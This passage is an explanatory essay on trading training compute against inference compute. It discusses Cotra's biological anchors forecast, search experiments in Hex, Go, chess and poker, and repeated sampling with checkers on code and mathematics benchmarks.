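# Trading training compute against inference compute when estimating a capability threshold

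## What a training-compute requirement assumes about running the model

A machine-learning system uses computation in two stages. Training compute is the very large amount that developers use once to set the model's parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference compute is the much smaller amount that whoever runs the finished model uses on each task. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. Because the totals are enormous, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A training run of 1e24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) is 2 OOM larger than a run of 1e22 FLOP.

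Many forecasts of advanced AI rest on a training-compute requirement, the amount of training compute at which the forecaster expects a stated capability to appear. The forecaster estimates this requirement, then predicts the date by projecting when somebody will be able to afford it. But a smaller model can often match a larger one if its users let it search, try repeatedly or reason for longer, so any estimate in training FLOP depends on an assumption about how the model will be run. That assumption is explicit in the best-known calculation of this kind, the "biological anchors" forecast of 2020.

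### From the brain to a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) aims to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive. Ajeya Cotra uses the term for software with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, which she defines as a tenfold speed-up of economic growth. As she explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she asked the narrower question of when somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that would bring about this change once many copies of it were at work.

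Cotra associates older forecasts with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would cost about $1,000 or $10,000. Their method tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. It counted the cost of running a mind but left out the cost of finding the right program to run. Cotra also started from the compute needed to match the brain, but used it to estimate the compute needed for training.

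Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation is 1e15 FLOP per second, taken from work by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten operations. Because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, each neuron's internal processing would have to take about a thousand times more computation than a synapse's to change the estimate. Cotra then adjusts for engineering differences. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might reduce the requirement by 1 order of magnitude (OOM), but human designs tend to be a couple of OOM worse than nature's (she compares cameras with eyes). The resulting model runs on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which is one second of the model's experience when it works at human speed.

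Cotra then converts the compute needed to run the model into a parameter count. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, a single run from input to output that produces one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. She assumes 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second, in line with human speech, reading and reaction times. From the resulting range, she chooses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies a model with about 3e14 parameters.

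Size then determines how much data the model needs, and data determines the training bill:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its parameter count. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether the model did better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such horizons the model must train on, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8 in Cotra's extrapolation from existing systems. She applies the formula to a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person does. With a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and about 3e9 parameters, the formula gives about 2e25 FLOP.

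The horizon of a transformative model is her largest source of uncertainty, so she splits the calculation into three cases by horizon and adds three others with different biological reference points.

| Hypothesis | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Fixes computation when run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: computation in a brain from birth to age 32, scaled up | ~1e28 | 5% | No |
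| Neural network, short horizon (median 32 seconds) | ~1e31 | 20% | Yes |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | ~3e33 | 10% | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon (median 8.8 hours) | ~3e34 | 30% | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon (median 1 year) | ~1e38 | 15% | Yes |
| Evolution: computation in all nervous systems since the first | ~1e41 | 10% | No |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that none of these would be enough. The exact figures are not reliable. Multiplying the central values gives about 2e32 for the short horizon, roughly twenty times the stated median, and Cotra told Filan that her overall answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

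All of these requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. To estimate a date, Cotra projects how far better algorithms will lower the requirement, how cheap computation will become and how much a developer will be willing to spend on one run, then finds when the affordable amount of compute exceeds the required amount. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the original result as a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. That median now looks too late, because Cotra appears to have underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, according to an analysis cited in Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten).

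### Where the calculation fixes the running cost

As the right-hand column of the table shows, the four hypotheses that fix F at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second carry 75% of the weight. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses estimate total training compute directly and are compatible with models of many sizes. So most of Cotra's probability is on hypotheses that assume how much compute the model uses when it runs before they estimate training compute.

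Because of this, a finding that makes training more efficient can push the forecast later, as a forum discussion of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla showed. Chinchilla's developers had found that for a given training budget one should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, and that earlier models were too large for the data they had seen. Jacob Hilton calculated that if data must grow in proportion to P rather than P^0.8, a model 100,000 times larger than current ones needs ten times more training compute than Cotra's formula had estimated. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the finding was good news for efficiency and should bring the date closer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* answered that both were right. Actual progress should speed up, but the forecast moves later because its parameter count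 stays fixed at whatever uses about as much computation as a brain. However good smaller models become, the method still bases its date on when a "sufficiently expensive model", in nostalgebraist's words, can be trained.

Chinchilla probably had little practical effect on the forecast, since Cotra had already put substantial weight on data growing in line with model size or faster, as nostalgebraist acknowledged in the same comment. Cotra also lets the requirement fall in later years as algorithms improve, but that adjustment applies to total training compute. The structural complaint still holds for the 2020 estimate, which has no natural way to represent a smaller model that does the same work by running for longer.

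Cotra acknowledges at several points in her report that the compute needed to run a model can vary. In a footnote, she notes that researchers can choose how many forward passes a model makes per second, and that her figures assume human speed. This choice affects how fast the model runs more than how much compute it uses on a task, since a model that runs a thousand times faster gets through a thousand subjective seconds in one real second, using the same compute for each. More relevantly, she remarks that one could design a system that uses a lot of computation but has very few parameters. Her example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which searched huge numbers of positions with a comparatively small evaluation function. She expects researchers to push in this direction because models with fewer parameters need less training data.

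She comes closest to discussing this trade in a passage on short reasoning steps. She writes that one might train a model to perform single steps and compose them into a long chain of deduction or a large tree search to reach a complex decision. The model could then learn to imitate the result directly. In that passage, though, the extra computation serves to shorten the horizon H, so that each training sample takes less compute. It does not substitute for model size.

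Cotra notes that changing the compute needed to run the model by 1 OOM changes the training requirement by about 2 OOM, because a larger model uses more compute per second of training and also needs more seconds. In the formula, dividing both F (compute per second of running) and P (parameter count) by ten reduces training compute by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. If a model a tenth of the assumed size could do the same task by thinking longer once deployed, the medium-horizon median would fall from 3e34 FLOP to around 5e32. If the developers had to include the long thinking in training as well, F would stay the same and only the data term would shrink, reducing the requirement by a factor of about six.

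### What training and running a language model cost

Cotra's formula multiplies the cost of running the model by the amount of running that training involves. For language models the same idea takes a simpler form, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in AI, uses in a study of this very trade. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, give the two standard approximations:

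training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is about 6 operations per parameter per token.

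A model the size of Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7e10 × 1.4e12, or about 5.9e23 FLOP. Running it takes 1.4e11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4e14 FLOP. Training therefore uses as much compute as about 4 billion such answers. This ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in an answer, so it doesn't depend on the model's size. If the same model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies, training uses only as much compute as about 42 million answers.

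Villalobos and Atkinson also offer a rule of thumb that a single inference takes close to the square root of the compute used in training, with a good deal of scatter. This roughly follows when developers scale data in proportion to the parameter count N, because training compute then grows with N squared and compute per token grows with N.

In both approximations, N should count only the parameters active on each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are a fraction of the total. The 2N rule also leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes noticeable when the text is very long. For long reasoning, 2N is therefore more a lower bound than an estimate.

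### Trading one kind of compute for the other

Users can apply more compute to a trained model in several ways. They can sample many attempts at a task and keep one that passes a checker, meaning anything that tells right answers from wrong ones, such as a set of software tests. Without a checker, they can sample many answers and take the most common one. In a game or a proof, they can run a tree search, in which the model proposes moves and evaluates the resulting positions, and the program explores the promising branches further. They can also have the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers can make the opposite trade by overtraining a small model, which means giving it more data than is efficient for its training budget, so that it needs less compute to run.

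Describing such trades requires three terms, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the capability is solving 60% of a fixed set of programming problems, and three models reach it in different ways.

| Model (invented) | Training (FLOP) | Inference per problem (FLOP) | Lowest total when the number of problems is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1e25 | 1e14 | above about 900 million |
| Medium | 1e24 | 1e16 | between about 900,000 and 900 million |
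| Small | 1e23 | 1e18 | below about 900,000 |

The three pairs of training and inference compute lie on one equal-capability curve, the set of all pairs that give the same performance. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference compute needed to replace 1 OOM of training compute, which is 2 here. Suppose also that a model trained on 1e22 FLOP never reaches 60%, however long its users run it, and that training beyond 1e25 FLOP doesn't reduce the inference compute needed any further. The trade then spans 2 OOM of training compute and 4 OOM of inference compute.

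Real tradeoff curves bend, so the analyst has to choose where the span of the tradeoff ends. Villalobos and Atkinson end it where the exchange rate gets worse than 6 to 1. Some limits are fixed rather than chosen, since nobody can take fewer than one sample from a model.

A smaller model also uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and data together, going from the large model to the medium one divides the parameters by about 3, so 100 times the inference compute produces about 300 times as many tokens. An exchange rate stated in attempts or tokens will therefore look worse than the same rate stated in FLOP.

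The last column of the table follows because a model is trained once but uses inference compute on every problem. For n problems, the large model uses a total of 1e25 + n × 1e14 FLOP, and the small one uses 1e23 + n × 1e18. A mathematician with a handful of conjectures should choose the small model, and a company with billions of customer requests should choose the large one. Villalobos and Atkinson note that total inference compute over a model's lifetime often greatly exceeds training compute, so firms that serve the public have a strong reason to keep inference compute per use low. The same firms can use far more compute per task for internal work or for a few customers.

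The distinction matters for the biological anchors forecast because Cotra's date marks when somebody can afford to train the model, whereas the transformation she has in mind comes from running many copies of it. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a 2020 price for training that she calls optimistic, a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would cost ten cents a second to run, or $360 an hour. A user who makes up for a smaller model with a hundred times that much inference would pay $36,000 an hour. That may be a good price for proving an important theorem, but it is far too high for a customer-service call. Tom Davidson's later extension of the framework, written for Open Philanthropy, models the possibility of reaching full automation sooner by spending heavily at run time.

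## Hex, Go and poker: search in place of training

Board games are well suited to measuring the trade-off between training and inference compute, because a program can search ahead for as long as its operator allows and each game has a clear winner. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules, and because the rules are simple enough for a graphics processor to run thousands of games at once.

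### How the Hex experiment worked

Jones trained his players with AlphaZero, an algorithm from the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, together with an estimate of who will win. A program could simply play the move with the highest probability. AlphaZero uses the network to guide a tree search instead:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that look strong or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
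2. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move on the path.
3. The program repeats this a set number of times, adding a position (a node) to the tree each time, and then favours the moves it visited most.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that uses search to train its network. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's first choice, so the program plays against itself with the search switched on, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger.

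Jones trained about 200 networks in this way on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during the runs, which gave him players at many levels of training compute. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, and Jones turned the results into Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, with a 200-point lead corresponding to about 75% of games. Because only differences matter, Jones fixed the scale by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Weaker players therefore have negative ratings. Random play on the 9×9 board is rated about 2,000 points below perfect play.

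In the main experiment, every player searched 64 nodes per move. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, and each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On Jones's fitted line, perfect play on the 9×9 board takes a little over 1e16 FLOP. This is the kind of training-compute requirement forecasters look for, and it is a single number because Jones fixed the search at 64 nodes.

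### Ten times the training or fifteen times the search

Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and rated them again with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. As the tree grew, each snapshot's rating rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. The combinations of training and inference compute that reached the same Elo formed nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for a given Elo by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of a single-node search.

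A factor of 15 is about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM), so replacing 1 OOM of training compute takes about 1.2 OOM of inference compute. A model trained with 100 times less compute therefore needs about 225 times (15 × 15) as much inference compute on every move to play equally well.

That example is close to the limit of what Jones tested. Inference compute per move is the number of nodes multiplied by the compute needed to run the network once. If the smaller run trains the same network and stops early, 225 times the compute means 225 nodes for every node the better-trained player uses, which is within Jones's limit of 512. If the smaller run also uses a network a tenth of the size, each node takes a tenth of the compute, so the player needs 2,250 nodes for every one, which is more than Jones tested.

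The two factors also apply to very different amounts of compute. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters, which uses about 500,000 FLOP per pass, can reach perfect play on the 9×9 board. Suppose one developer trains such a network with 1e16 FLOP and plays without further search, while another trains one with 1e14 FLOP and searches 225 nodes per move. The second developer uses about 1.1e8 FLOP per move, so the training compute saved is enough for about 90 million moves, or more than a million games.

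Jones had expected inference compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised by how easily one replaced the other. He suggests, in a reflection he did not test, that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions the program might meet. This explains the difference in the absolute amounts of compute, but it doesn't predict a factor of 15.

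He also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same odds arise in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He suggests that more compute may give a player a larger pool of strategies to pick the best from. He treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone finds them in other games.

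How far the exchange rate applies beyond Hex is uncertain. Hex has unusually simple rules, and Jones thought the smoothness of his curves might be specific to the game. His networks were also tiny, and the 500,000-parameter one was about 140,000 times smaller than Chinchilla. The most important difference is probably that his search used the exact rules of the game, so every future position it considered could really occur, and the program could recognise a won game with certainty. A program that plans a negotiation has to guess how the other side will respond, and its errors can accumulate as it looks further ahead.

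### Where the exchange rate changes

Villalobos and Atkinson replicated the Hex experiment and fitted a formula to the results:

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

C is training compute, M is the number of nodes in the search and E is a constant. Each σ is an S-curve whose parameters set where it starts to rise, where it levels off and how sharply it bends. Because the two terms add, a given increase in search adds as many Elo points to a weak network as to a strong one. The exchange rate at any point is the slope of the training curve divided by the slope of the search curve, so it changes wherever either curve flattens.

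At low skill, a little over 1.6 OOM of extra inference compute (a factor of about 40) replaces 1 OOM of training. At high skill the rate almost reverses, and 1.1 OOM of inference (a factor of about 13) replaces 1.6 OOM of training. Villalobos and Atkinson explain that larger networks alone don't reach perfect play in their data. Beyond about −500 Elo a player needs more search to improve, so extra training brings smaller gains while search still helps. As play approaches perfection, neither kind of compute can replace the other, because a single combination minimises both and reducing either one makes the player worse.

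Jones's exchange rate of 1.2 falls between the refit's rates of 1.6 at low skill and about 0.7 at high skill. It may be roughly an average over levels of play. However, the analyses also used different data, since Villalobos and Atkinson fitted only networks that grew according to one fixed scaling policy.

The maximum span was 1.6 OOM in both training and inference. A forecaster who ignored search could therefore overestimate the training needed for a middling level of Hex by a factor of about 40. For perfect play, the training requirement would be nearly fixed, but the forecaster would also have to specify a minimum amount of search. The span widened when Villalobos and Atkinson combined search with a trade between network size and length of training, and the total in Hex was close to the sum of the two separate spans.

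### Go: the same network below and above the best humans

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues describe, used the same kind of training on Go, a much harder game. Its final network trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. When the program played the network's preferred move without search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move on a machine with four of Google's AI chips, its rating rose to 5,185.

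Top human professionals typically have ratings of around 3,600 to 3,800, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). The same weights therefore play better than the best humans with search and worse than them without it. If the Elo formula holds for a gap as large as 2,130 points, the network without search would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

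Silver and colleagues did not calculate an exchange rate, however. They rated the player throughout the 40 days of training with 0.4 seconds of search per move, but rated it without search only after training ended. These ratings therefore don't show how much more training the network would have needed to gain 2,130 points without search. The network also learned by imitating searches during those 40 days, so its rating without search doesn't represent a program developed without search.

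An appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives more detailed measurements for KataGo, an open-source Go program. Without search, KataGo's latest network at the time played like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. Compared with no search, searching 8 positions per move added about 325 points, and searching 512 added about 1,762, which brought the rating to 4,500, over 600 points above the highest-ranked human. This rating depends on the assumption that gains measured between versions of KataGo carry over to games against people.

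KataGo networks of different strengths gained similar amounts as the search grew, so their curves had nearly the same shape on a logarithmic scale, with the stronger networks higher up. The additive Hex formula predicts this same pattern, although Go is a far more complex game. The Go curves were closer to straight lines than to S-curves, perhaps because play at that level still had plenty of room for improvement.

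### Chess: moving the search into training

Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more compute in training so that the finished program need not search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this goes in chess. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates directly from the board.

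Their largest network had 270 million parameters. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its Lichess rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament, which included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same approach:

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
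|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | None | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish | 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

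Making the transformer 30 times larger added 274 points, whereas adding search gained 478 for AlphaZero's value network and 440 for Leela's. The comparison is rough because the programs differed in training method and inputs. Still, the largest transformer almost matched AlphaZero with full search on puzzles, which suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of search.

However, the transformer uses a lot of compute per move because it evaluates every legal move separately. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and each evaluation processes 79 tokens, which comes to about 1.3e12 FLOP per move by the 2N rule. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and applies nearly all of them to each of the 64 squares, so 400 simulations take about 1.4e12 FLOP. On this rough count, the transformer without search uses about as much compute per move as AlphaZero with search, and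 its rating is still 171 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues were not trying to build an efficient engine, and they note that other researchers' chess transformers of similar size play better with less computation. Their experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to approximate a search, but it doesn't show that this saves inference compute.

The approximation also did not fully close the gap to Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether larger networks would. A chess master who reviewed the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more reliably than people do. In completely won positions, the transformer sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move whenever it and the network agreed that all of the top five moves were almost certain to win, so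 the "searchless" player still relied on search in some endings.

The two Stockfish rows show how much the search method matters. Both settings use about 1.5 seconds per position, but Stockfish rates 224 points higher when it can divide the time between moves as it likes. AlphaZero similarly gained from searching selectively. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluated far fewer positions than Stockfish in their original match and compensated by using its network to focus on the most promising lines. An exchange rate therefore depends on the search algorithm as well as the game.

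### Poker: search with hidden cards

Poker is harder to search because players can't see each other's cards. In Hex or chess, a program can analyse the current position and ignore the rest of the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin-tossing game to explain why this fails in poker. One player sees the coin and can either sell it or let the opponent guess how it landed. If heads sells for more than tails, the first player has more reason to keep playing with tails, so the opponent should guess tails 75% of the time. If the prices are reversed, the opponent should guess heads 75% of the time, although nothing about the guessing has changed. A poker program also has to consider what its opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier.

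Poker programs therefore start with a "blueprint", a strategy for the whole game that developers compute in advance. The full game is too large to solve, so they solve a simplified version that groups similar situations into buckets and treats each bucket as one situation. Computing the blueprint corresponds to training. Brown and Sandholm added a search during play. It works out a more detailed strategy for the current part of the game, using the blueprint to estimate what the opponent could have obtained in other parts.

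They measured how much a perfect opponent could win from each strategy, compared with what it could win from ideal play. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, and lower figures are better. These are the results for three simplified forms of Texas hold'em, using the search method that generally did best:

| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
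| Small flop game | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop game | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop game | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn game | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, search with 200 buckets does almost as well as a blueprint with 30,000, which is 150 times as many. The two are further apart in the large flop game, at 49.1 against 41.4. In the turn game, no blueprint in the table comes close to search with 200 buckets. Extending the trend in the results, including those for 2,000 buckets, suggests that a blueprint would need roughly 80,000 to 600,000 times as many buckets as search to match it, depending on which part of the trend one extends. The turn has only about 55 million distinct situations per betting sequence, so such a blueprint would have about one bucket for every few situations, and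 the trend could easily break down before then.

These multiples aren't directly comparable to Jones's factor of 15. A bucket count indicates the size of the advance calculation, but it doesn't measure FLOP. The results show how much advance calculation search can replace, but not how much computation the search used.

More search can also make a poker program worse. A simpler method, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, did surprisingly well in most of the games, but in the large flop game with 30,000 buckets it raised the possible losses from 41.4 to 396.8. The gain from inference compute in poker depended on finding a search method that handled hidden information well. Later methods also reduced the compute that search needed. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes an experiment in which a program looked only part of the way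 to the end of the game, which avoided solving a problem about 10,000 times larger with very little loss in quality.

Noam Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 study, now works at OpenAI and uses the poker results to argue for giving language models more inference compute. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual computer poker competition had become a contest to build larger models. In 2015 his group's program Claudico lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands over 80,000 hands. In 2017 its successor Libratus, which used the new search methods, became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown presents the poker comparison alongside AlphaGo Zero's results with and without search.

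This is Brown's account of why his own approach succeeded, and his employer sells models that use a lot of inference compute. The matches also don't isolate the effect of search, since two years of other work separated the programs. The published comparisons are better evidence because they hold the game and the blueprint fixed while adding search. Brown made the connection to language models before he joined OpenAI. In a podcast interview with Imbue (2023), while he was at the research laboratory FAIR, he said that researchers were scaling up training but "the inference cost is still fixed".

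## Code and mathematics: many attempts and a checker

A board-game program can search because the rules define which positions are wins. A language model that writes software or solves a mathematics problem has no such rules to search with, but its users can often check whether an attempt worked. They can run a program against tests, or give a proof to a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They can therefore use repeated sampling, which means making many attempts and keeping one that passes a checker.

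### Why each extra attempt helps less

Researchers measure the results in two ways. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is right, and it assumes that somebody can check every attempt. N@k is the share solved when the model makes k attempts but the system may submit only n of them, chosen without access to the answers. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used n@k to imitate programming contests, which penalise wrong submissions. However the system chooses, n@k cannot exceed pass@k, and the two are equal when n equals k.

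For a single problem, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance of at least one success, and reaching 63% takes 10,000. A model that is 100 times less likely to succeed on each attempt therefore needs about 100 times as many attempts for the same chance of at least one success.

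With repeated attempts, the chance of failure on a single problem falls exponentially, but the unsolved share of a whole benchmark falls far more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. If p is the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, then after k attempts the model has solved nearly all the problems where p is well above 1/k and very few of those where it is well below. The unsolved share therefore tracks the share of problems with p below about 1/k. For example, if the share of problems with p below any value x is x^0.3, the unsolved share after many attempts is roughly proportional to k^−0.3. This is a power law, and every tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share.

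The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a single attempt succeeds 23% of the time.

| Attempts | Unsolved, if all problems are equally hard | Unsolved, if difficulty varies as above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | practically none | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 6% |

A model's success rate on one attempt is not enough to predict what it can do with a thousand. That depends on how many problems it has a very small but nonzero chance of solving on each attempt.

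### Three early results

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on grade-school arithmetic word problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps, in a benchmark called GSM8K. No automatic test exists for such problems when the answer is unknown, so they trained a checker. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 of the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the checker, to predict that label from the text. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the checker scored highest.

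With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expresses this gain in terms of training compute. Because all GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger model took about 26 times more compute to train, and fine-tuning the checker added about 0.05% to the smaller model's training compute.

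The small system writes 100 solutions and a checker of the same size reads them, which takes roughly the compute of 200 answers from the small model. Since that model is 26 times smaller than the large one, this is about eight times the compute of one answer from the large model. About 0.9 OOM of inference compute therefore replaced 1.4 OOM of training compute. This is better than the ratio Jones measured in Hex, where it took 1.2 OOM of inference compute to replace 1 OOM of training compute. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because the 175-billion-parameter model was much too large for its training data by the standard that Chinchilla later set. A better-balanced model could have reached the same score with less training compute.

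Cobbe and colleagues also extrapolated from models that give one answer per problem, and estimated that reaching 80% on GSM8K would take about 1e16 parameters, though they called the extrapolation naive. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% using a generator with 1.3 billion parameters and a separate checker. The generator was nearly 8 million times smaller than the estimate. Better training data also contributed, so the checker does not explain the whole difference.

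DeepMind's AlphaCode took repeated sampling much further, to a million attempts per problem. It wrote programs for competitive programming problems, which come with a few example inputs and outputs, while the organisers keep the full tests hidden. AlphaCode discarded every program that failed the examples, which removed more than 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, so it ran the survivors on new inputs, grouped together those that behaved alike, and submitted up to ten programs from different groups. In simulated entries to ten contests, its average ranking was within the top 54.3% of participants. Li and colleagues give these solve rates on their validation problems, with ten submissions allowed:

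| System | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Each tenfold increase in samples raised the share of problems solved by two to seven percentage points. Grouping the samples to choose better submissions helped as much as one such increase, since the 41-billion-parameter model solved 31.8% of the problems either with a million samples and no grouping or with 100,000 samples and grouping. When Li and colleagues picked the ten submissions at random, extra samples brought no improvement.

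Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether such gains were general. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four benchmarks of mathematics and code, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from public software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of these bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%. With the same supporting software, five attempts per bug from the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

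The 56% figure is pass@250, with attempts checked by the same tests that the benchmark uses for grading, whereas the single-attempt system that scored 43% had to get its answer right without those tests. A programmer with a new bug usually has no finished test for the repair either, so 56% is closer to an upper limit than to what they could expect. The tests were also unreliable on 34 of the 300 bugs, where the same repair could pass on one run and fail on the next. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result, and they found a similar trend when they left the 34 bugs out.

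Some of the gains from repeated attempts in mathematics may be partly luck. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on the MATH benchmark of competition-style problems to 57% with 10,000 attempts. Only the final answer counts on MATH, and many of the answers are short numbers that a model could guess. Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions with correct final answers that a stronger model, Llama 3 8B, gave to GSM8K problems. They found valid reasoning in over 90%, including on problems that the model rarely solved. That share could well be lower for a much weaker model on harder problems.

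### How much training the attempts replace

Villalobos and Atkinson used AlphaCode's results to estimate how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. When the system could submit only ten answers, a developer could train with a tenth of the compute and make up for it with about 28 times more inference compute (1.45 orders of magnitude), but could not offset a larger cut in training compute. This limit did not seem to depend on the model's scale, although they had little confidence in that because the data covered a narrow range.

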